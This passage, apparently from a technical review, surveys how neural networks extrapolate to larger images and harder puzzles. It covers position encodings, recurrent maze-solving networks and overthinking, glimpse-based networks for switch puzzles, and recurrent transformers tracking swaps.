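RPE-2D leads in every column, but its lead is clear only at 1,024 pixels. FID is also unreliable here. The ordinary RoPE model has an FID of 17.3 at its training size of 256 pixels and a better one at 384 (lower is better). Its sFID, a variant that uses features that keep some spatial arrangement, worsens sharply from 11.1 to 37.8. RPE-2D has a much better sFID than the repairs, with 14.4 at 384 pixels and 18.2 at 512, compared with 26.1 and 34.3 for YaRN.

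Random positions account for only part of the RPE-2D scores, which also depend on random cropping in training, the log-ratio attention multiplier and a change to the timing of the noise-removal steps. Without those additions, the FID at 512 pixels is 20.8, worse than YaRN's 19.1, although the sFID of 27.3 is still better. *LEDiT* (2025) drops explicit position encoding. Some of its layers let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and a small convolution adds local context, so the network can infer positions from the order of the patches.

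## Can models trained on small visual puzzles solve larger ones?

Unlike an enlarged photograph, which keeps the same label, a larger puzzle has a new answer that takes more steps to find. In mazes, the number of steps can grow quickly. In the standard test mazes, a 9 by 9 grid of cells contains 25 fixed positions, and the program that draws the maze opens walls between neighbouring positions until exactly one route connects any two. The longest possible route visits all 25 positions in 24 moves. A 59 by 59 maze is less than seven times as wide but has 900 positions, so its longest possible route takes 899 moves, more than 37 times as many.

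A network with a fixed number of layers can take only a fixed number of steps. In these maze images, each cell is 2 pixels wide and neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart. A 3 by 3 filter carries information one pixel per layer, so a convolutional network that traces the corridors needs about four layers per move. Enlarging the picture of a 9 by 9 maze would increase the number of pixels without adding moves to the solution.

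Puzzles like this also lack the local clues that classifiers rely on. *Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the globality degree, the smallest number of patches that together carry a set amount of information about the answer. In one of its puzzles, lines connect 2n dots into either one ring or two rings of n, and the model must tell which. The connections of any n − 1 dots give no information about the answer. A pretrained transformer still classified ImageNet photographs well with 90% of the patches hidden in both training and testing, but it could not learn the ring puzzle once 30% were hidden.

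### Repeating one block

One solution is to build a network whose number of steps can change after training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) applied a block of four convolutional layers repeatedly to its own output. Every repetition uses the same weights, so the network can run for more steps on a harder maze. They compared it with feed-forward networks of the same depth, in which every block has its own weights.

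Networks that repeat one block and feed-forward networks were both trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 cells and tested on mazes of 13 by 13. They marked the pixels on the shortest route, and a maze counted as solved only if every pixel was right. At a depth of 44 layers, the repeated-block network solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the feed-forward network solved 22.5%. The gap ranged from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points across the five depths compared, so sharing weights alone helps only modestly.

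Extra iterations made a bigger difference. A network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and running it for five more at test time raised that to more than 70%. A feed-forward network can't be extended this way, because its last block has learned to complete the computation, not to continue it.

### Overthinking

Extra iterations helped at first, but when the network ran for much longer than in training, its accuracy fell, and on much larger mazes it failed completely. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and propose two changes to prevent it.

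The first change, called recall, feeds the original maze back in at every iteration. If x is the maze, φ_k the network's internal maps after k iterations and r the repeated block, then

φ_k = r([φ_{k−1}, x])

where the brackets mean that the program stacks the two sets of maps together. Without recall, the network receives the maze only once, and small errors in the maps can gradually erase it.

Bansal and colleagues also change the training. They run the network for a random number of iterations n, treat the result as a fresh starting point, and train the network to reach the solution within k more iterations, where k is also random and n + k is at most 30. Since the network has no count of the iterations already run, it has to learn an update that works at any stage. They combine this with the usual training on all 30 iterations.

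The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of network reached at any number of iterations. All of them trained on 9 by 9 mazes.

| Network | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2% | 0% |
| Repeated block | 85.6% | 0% |
| Repeated block, new training | 86.1% | 0% |
| Repeated block, recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Repeated block, recall and new training | 99.9% | 97.3% |

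On the 59 by 59 mazes, the new training achieves nothing without recall. With recall, it adds 14.6 points and reduces the standard deviation between training runs from 15.1 points to 0.7. These results use each network's best iteration count, which favours networks that overthink, since in practice nobody would know when to stop them. Bansal and colleagues also dropped any network that scored below 99% on its training mazes, which removed one in five of the maze networks with recall.

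One experiment tested whether recall works as intended. Networks solved a 13 by 13 maze for 50 iterations, and then their internal maps were replaced with those from a different maze. Networks without recall never recovered. Networks with recall still ended with the correct solution to the original maze in 97% to 100% of cases.

On 201 by 201 mazes, the best network solved 74 of 100 after about 2,000 iterations. In another 20, its output had one wrong pixel out of 166,464. The paper also shows one solved maze of 801 by 801 cells. The caption gives 10,000 iterations and the main text 20,000, but the stated depth of 100,004 layers fits only 20,000, because each iteration has five layers, including the one added by recall. This example shows that the process can stay stable for that long, but it does not give a success rate.

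Chess puzzles can get harder while the board stays the same size. When trained on the easiest 600,000 puzzles and tested on the next 100,000, the plain repeated block reached 78.8% accuracy, and the version with both changes reached 82.7%. On much harder puzzles, accuracy seemed to hit a ceiling that neither change removed.

Overthinking also occurs outside vision. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies symbolic reasoning in transformers that repeat their layers. It reports that models trained with a fixed number of loops usually got worse when run for too many, while a model trained with varying numbers of loops did not.

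### Did the maze networks learn an algorithm?

A network that trains on tiny mazes and then solves ones hundreds of cells wide appears to have learned a general procedure. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* by changing the mazes in ways other than size. They used the best network from Bansal and colleagues and PI-Net, which is designed to reach the same result from any starting state.

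With 3,000 iterations, the network from Bansal and colleagues solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. But in all its training mazes, the start cell had exactly one open neighbour. When the start could have several, its accuracy fell from 100% to 72% on 9 by 9 mazes, the size it was trained on, while PI-Net's fell from 100% to 94%. With 100 mazes, the 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, much less than the 28-point drop. The failure rate stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew, so this weakness has little to do with size.

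Accuracy also dropped quickly when the test mazes contained loops, however many iterations the network ran. The training mazes had only one route between any two points. The errors suggest that the network does something like dead-end filling, an algorithm that repeatedly closes off any cell with only one way out until only the route remains. This works on mazes without loops but leaves every loop in place, since a cell on a loop always has at least two ways out. Across 143,000 mazes of different sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong.

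The match is imperfect because dead-end filling correctly handles a start cell with several neighbours, and the network often does not. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an approximation of the algorithm. They also trained new networks on mazes with loops, made by opening 1% of the walls at random. These networks were much more accurate across the mixed test set, but the researchers could not identify an algorithm that matched their behaviour. Training on more varied image sizes had helped classifiers handle a wider range of sizes, whereas adding loops to the training mazes made these networks extrapolate less well to larger mazes.

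Knutson and colleagues also found that the networks' internal maps usually end up alternating between two states, in 79% of 9 by 9 mazes and 98% of 59 by 59 mazes. This challenges Bansal and colleagues' explanation that their original networks worked because the maps settle on a fixed point. The output was correct even when the maps alternated, so a stable answer matters more than a stable internal state.

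### Networks that output moves

Marking the route on an image of a maze suits convolutional networks, because they can work out each pixel's label from its neighbours. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) wanted a task that would be harder to solve with a local rule. Their Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network whose neurons each process a short history of their own inputs, has to output a list of up to 100 moves (left, right, up, down or wait). It runs for 75 internal steps and uses attention to gather information from the image. They left out position encodings, partly so that the network could run on larger mazes.

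The Continuous Thought Machine was trained on 39 by 39 mazes. For a route of more than 100 moves, a program moved the start point to the last valid position on the predicted path and ran the network again. With these restarts, accuracy was nearly perfect for routes of any length on 39 by 39 mazes but began to drop on 99 by 99 mazes. Darlow and colleagues think the drop is probably due to the greater distance between start and target. Because the restarts account for much of the added route length, the long-route results show that the network can repeat the task it was trained on. The 99 by 99 test better measures how it handles a larger image.

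Sokoban is a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a convolutional recurrent network trained on 10 by 10 levels with four boxes. Like early image classifiers, it ended in a fully connected layer that accepts only one grid size. They replaced that layer with simple readouts that predict the next move at every square and pool the predictions over the grid. They fitted the readouts on training-size levels, whereas FixRes retrains a classifier's last layers at the new size.

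In an outside collection of levels, the modified network solved 221 of 486 (45%) that were no larger than 10 by 10, 38 of 203 (19%) that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 (13%) that were larger in both. Larger levels can also have more boxes and harder layouts, so the falling success rate does not isolate the effect of size. A simpler test, using levels that consist of one long zigzag, comes closer. The network solved every zigzag level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, no matter how many extra steps it was given to compute before moving.

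### Loops and sketches in larger models

Researchers have tried similar ideas in general-purpose models, but the evidence so far is weaker. *AdaLoop* (2026) describes vision-language models that repeat part of their image processing. In one experiment, three versions trained with three iterations were run for more. The extra iterations did not improve accuracy, which stayed about the same in two versions and fell in the third. *LoopVL* (2026) includes a similar experiment but notes that the experiment does not establish length extrapolation.

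Another approach is to draw intermediate steps. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL on mazes. Both did well on the kind of maze they had trained on, but their scores dropped sharply on a set of 200 6×6 mazes. Producing visual sketches while solving those mazes helped Gemma3 but did not clearly help Qwen2.5-VL. In *Reasoning via Video* (2025), fine-tuning a video generator on easy mazes also improved its results on medium and hard ones. The comparison was with the same generator before fine-tuning, so it shows that some skill transferred but not whether accuracy held up as the mazes grew.

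Lotfi and colleagues also use sketches. For a maze, their model colours in the cells reachable from the start, a fixed distance at a time, until it reaches the target or runs out of cells. In the version they call inductive, each sketch depends only on the previous one, so the model can repeat the same step as often as needed. They report that this version generalises better to harder puzzles than one that draws the complete sketch at once.

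### Counting switches with small glimpses

All these networks receive the whole image at once. Madan and colleagues argue that this can lead a model to learn shortcuts that work only for the puzzle sizes in its training data. They instead propose a recurrent network that processes one small part of the image at a time.

The tests include the odd-or-even switch puzzle from the first section. The order of the switches doesn't matter in that puzzle, so the team added a state-machine puzzle of the same lengths in which it does. The model keeps track of a number (0, 1 or 2) and a direction (up or down), and arrows show which switch comes next. An unpressed switch moves the number one step in the current direction, wrapping round at the ends, and a pressed switch reverses the direction. Suppose the number starts at 0, the direction starts as up, and the switches are unpressed, pressed, unpressed,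 unpressed. The number goes to 1, back to 0 after the direction reverses, and then to 2. If the pressed switch came last, the final number would be 0.

At each step, the network receives a sharp crop 80 pixels wide and a second crop around the same point, 320 pixels wide and shrunk to 80. Together they cover about 11% of the canvas. A convolutional network encodes both crops, and an LSTM, the nonlinear recurrent network from the first section, updates its state. The LSTM then predicts where to look next, whether to stop, and whether the current switch is pressed. The network learned by imitating 50,000 routes from a program that knows where the switches are, with random noise added so that it could learn to correct mistakes.

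Madan and colleagues, who present most of their results as plots, found that the glimpse network stayed highly accurate on longer puzzles and at other image sizes. A whole-image model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, did well on puzzles with 2 to 10 switches after fine-tuning, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. The scoring was stricter for the glimpse network, which failed a puzzle if it missed any switch, even when its final answer was right.

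The team also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The models sometimes missed switches or misread arrows, and sometimes lost track of the puzzle's state even when they seemed to have read the picture correctly. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results don't show how current products perform.

### Separating locality from recurrence

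The glimpse network differs from Qwen in both input and architecture, so Madan and colleagues changed one at a time to separate their effects.

| Input at each step | Network | Puzzle | Beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small glimpse and blurred surroundings | LSTM | both | accuracy stays high |
| Whole image | the same recurrent network | odd or even | accuracy falls |
| Glimpse and whole image | the same recurrent network | odd or even | accuracy falls |
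| The same series of glimpses | transformer | state machine | accuracy falls |
| The same series of glimpses | Mamba | state machine | accuracy falls |
| The same series of glimpses | xLSTM | state machine | accuracy falls |

Adding the whole image to the glimpses made extrapolation worse, even though it gave the network more information. The networks performed similarly at the training length, so this is the best evidence for shortcuts. Small inputs are not enough for extrapolation. When every architecture received the same glimpses, the transformer failed, as did Mamba, which has a linear update, and xLSTM, a newer relative of the LSTM that Madan and colleagues also class as linear. A larger fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-VL with 27 billion parameters, did not generalise either.

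A simpler version of the odd-or-even puzzle shows the bits as a row of white and grey blocks, which removes the need to search. The recurrent network with local input still extrapolated to much longer rows, and the whole-image model still failed.

In a harder version, the team removed the arrows, so the network had to find the switches itself. They let it zoom in and out and mark each visited switch with a black dot. The network still generalised. The dots record the visited places on the canvas, so the network does not have to keep a growing list of them in its own state.

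A larger glimpse makes the next switch easier to find but can contain several switches at once, which may allow a shortcut. In a sweep of sizes and resolutions, the setting described above did best. The sweep's score was accuracy divided by the number of steps, so a poor score could mean more errors or a slower search.

### Recall and root-finding

Madan and colleagues included one task that involves no state. The model has to say whether a target, such as a red L, appears among red Ts and green Ls. After training with fewer than 10 distractors, the fine-tuned Qwen model clearly outperformed the glimpse network on images with more. A model that processes all patches in parallel can check each one for the target, and extra distractors add no steps to that check. (This task is separate from the recall in Bansal and colleagues' networks, which refers to feeding the maze back in.)

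The fourth task is closer to practical use. The model has to find where a named function crosses zero in one subplot on a page of graphs. The training images had up to 6 subplots and up to 6 roots per function. No recurrent model pretrained on such images exists, so the experiment used Qwen2.5-VL, a transformer, fine-tuned with and without sharp glimpses 200 pixels wide. Both versions learned from the same written reasoning steps.

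| Test images | Whole image at 1,200 × 800, no glimpses | Whole image at 480 × 320, with glimpses | Whole image at 600 × 400, with glimpses | Whole image at 1,200 × 800, with glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range as training | 57.2% | 74.5% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| 7 to 9 subplots | 50.1% | 57.5% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| 7 to 10 roots | 32.6% | 61.6% | 65.9% | 67.1% |
| More of both | 35.5% | 50.9% | 59.7% | 57.5% |

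Glimpses help in every row, but they already add 25 points within the training range. Between the first row and the last, the model without glimpses drops 21.7 points and the best model with them drops 24.8. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reading the graphs more accurately, not from extrapolating better. When only the number of roots increases, glimpses do reduce the drop, from 24.6 points to 15.1. On a harder subset where the target subplot contains several functions, increasing the number of roots lowered the score from 26.6% to 1.1% for the model without glimpses and from 67.0% to 63.7% for the best model with them.

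The scoring may overstate all the models' performance on images with more roots. The score is the share of predicted roots that are correct, meaning within a quarter of a tick mark of a true root. A model that predicts only 6 of 10 roots, all correctly, would therefore score 100%. Madan and colleagues also advise caution about this row, because 7 to 10 roots is only slightly beyond the training range.

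### Are small glimpses and recurrence necessary and sufficient?

Madan and colleagues conclude that generalising to longer puzzles requires both local input and recurrence, and that the two together are sufficient. Their experiments support a narrower version of this claim.

The glimpse network was trained by imitation on where to look at every step, with extra labels for whether each switch was pressed. A designer had therefore already broken the puzzle into steps that stay the same at any length. The comparison with Qwen still holds, since Qwen's training text included the same glimpse positions, but it is unclear whether a glimpse network could discover such a procedure from final answers alone. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that learning where to look in general is unsolved. The extrapolation is also modest, at most twice the training length on the two main puzzles.

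The maze results show that a network doesn't have to be limited to part of the input at a time to solve larger puzzles. The networks from Bansal and colleagues receive the entire maze at every iteration and still solve mazes more than twenty times as wide as those in training. The same study includes a task that closely resembles the odd-or-even puzzle, in which the network must output, for each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, the network with recall and the new training solved 97.1% of 512-bit strings, with the whole string available throughout.

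Like the glimpse network, these networks combine only neighbouring information at each step, because their filters are small, even though they receive the whole input. In the whole-image versions of Madan and colleagues' network, a single step can use evidence from the entire canvas. Success on larger puzzles may therefore depend on how much of the puzzle one step can combine, rather than how much the model receives. No published experiment has tested this directly by running both designs on the same puzzles.

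Other whole-image recurrent networks have had mixed results. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2023) added a learned stopping rule to convolutional recurrent networks. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each iteration and stops when the scores add up to nearly 1. The networks trained on 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 mazes and were tested on 19 by 19 and 25 by 25. The second task was to judge whether two dots lie on the same dashed curve, with 9 to 18 segments per curve in training and 21 or 24 in testing. All images in the second task were 160 pixels wide, so only the number of steps grew.

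The networks from Veerabadran and colleagues ran for longer on harder problems and generalised to them without further training. Madan and colleagues note that these networks outperformed non-recurrent ones, but that their accuracy dropped sharply as the images grew, which they take as support for local input. They do not discuss the networks from Bansal and colleagues, which handled far larger mazes with a similar whole-image design. Recall is unlikely to explain the difference, because Veerabadran and colleagues also fed an encoding of the image into every iteration, but the random starting points that Bansal and colleagues used in training might.

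### How far recurrence extends the range

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, November 2026) measures how far a model that reuses its layers can extrapolate on a task without images. Transformers were trained to track five coloured balls through a series of swaps between five owners, given as a list of symbols. The recurrent transformer applies the same layers once for each swap, while the ordinary one has a fixed number of separate layers. Training used 2 to 10 swaps, and an answer counts as correct only if all five balls are in the right place.

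| Model | 11 to 19 swaps | 20 to 40 swaps | 40 to 80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0% | near 0% |
| Recurrent, 1 repeated layer | 90.6% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Recurrent, 4 repeated layers, twice as wide | 99.4% | 35.1% | 0.2% |

The first two models use about the same amount of computation during training, so the 62-point gap between them at 11 to 19 swaps comes mostly from reusing the weights. A bigger repeated block extends the range further, but even the best model fails almost completely at 40 to 80 swaps. Extra loops help a little. In a medium-sized model, running 25% more loops than swaps raised accuracy at 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%. Running three times as many lowered it to 24.4%, a mild form of overthinking, and no number of loops worked at 40 to 80 swaps.

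How the input represents each swap also matters. The smaller recurrent model scored 90.6% at 11 to 19 swaps with one symbol per swap and no position encoding. Adding the standard sinusoidal encoding cut this to 18.0%. When each swap was written as a short sentence, the model could learn the task only with the encoding, and it scored 0.3%.

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, offer a theoretical reason why position encodings harm extrapolation. They define a coordinate as any quantity that keeps taking new values as the input grows, such as a position or a count. If a model uses a coordinate to decide its answers and gets every training example right, a second model can give the same answers for all coordinate values seen in training and different answers beyond them. Both fit the training data equally well, but the second is wrong on some longer input, so the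 data cannot determine which model training will produce. A model that uses only comparisons, such as whether two symbols are the same, meets every possible case on short inputs.

The same argument applies to a maze network that learns to count its iterations, which Bansal and colleagues discourage by using random starting points. The argument cannot fully explain the results on swaps, since the models without position encodings also failed on long sequences. He and Wu suggest that soft matching, as in ordinary attention, can itself act as a coordinate because its graded scores reflect distance. Jung and colleagues did not test this.

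The recurrent transformer attends to the entire list of swaps at every loop, while the GRU in the M²RNN experiments tracked three shuffled objects one step at a time. The GRU stayed nearly perfect at four times its training length, but the best recurrent transformer scored 35.1% at two to four times its own. The comparison is only suggestive, because the recurrent transformer tracked five balls and trained on much shorter sequences, but it agrees with Madan and colleagues' finding that a recurrent network extrapolates better when each step brings in only a small part of the problem.
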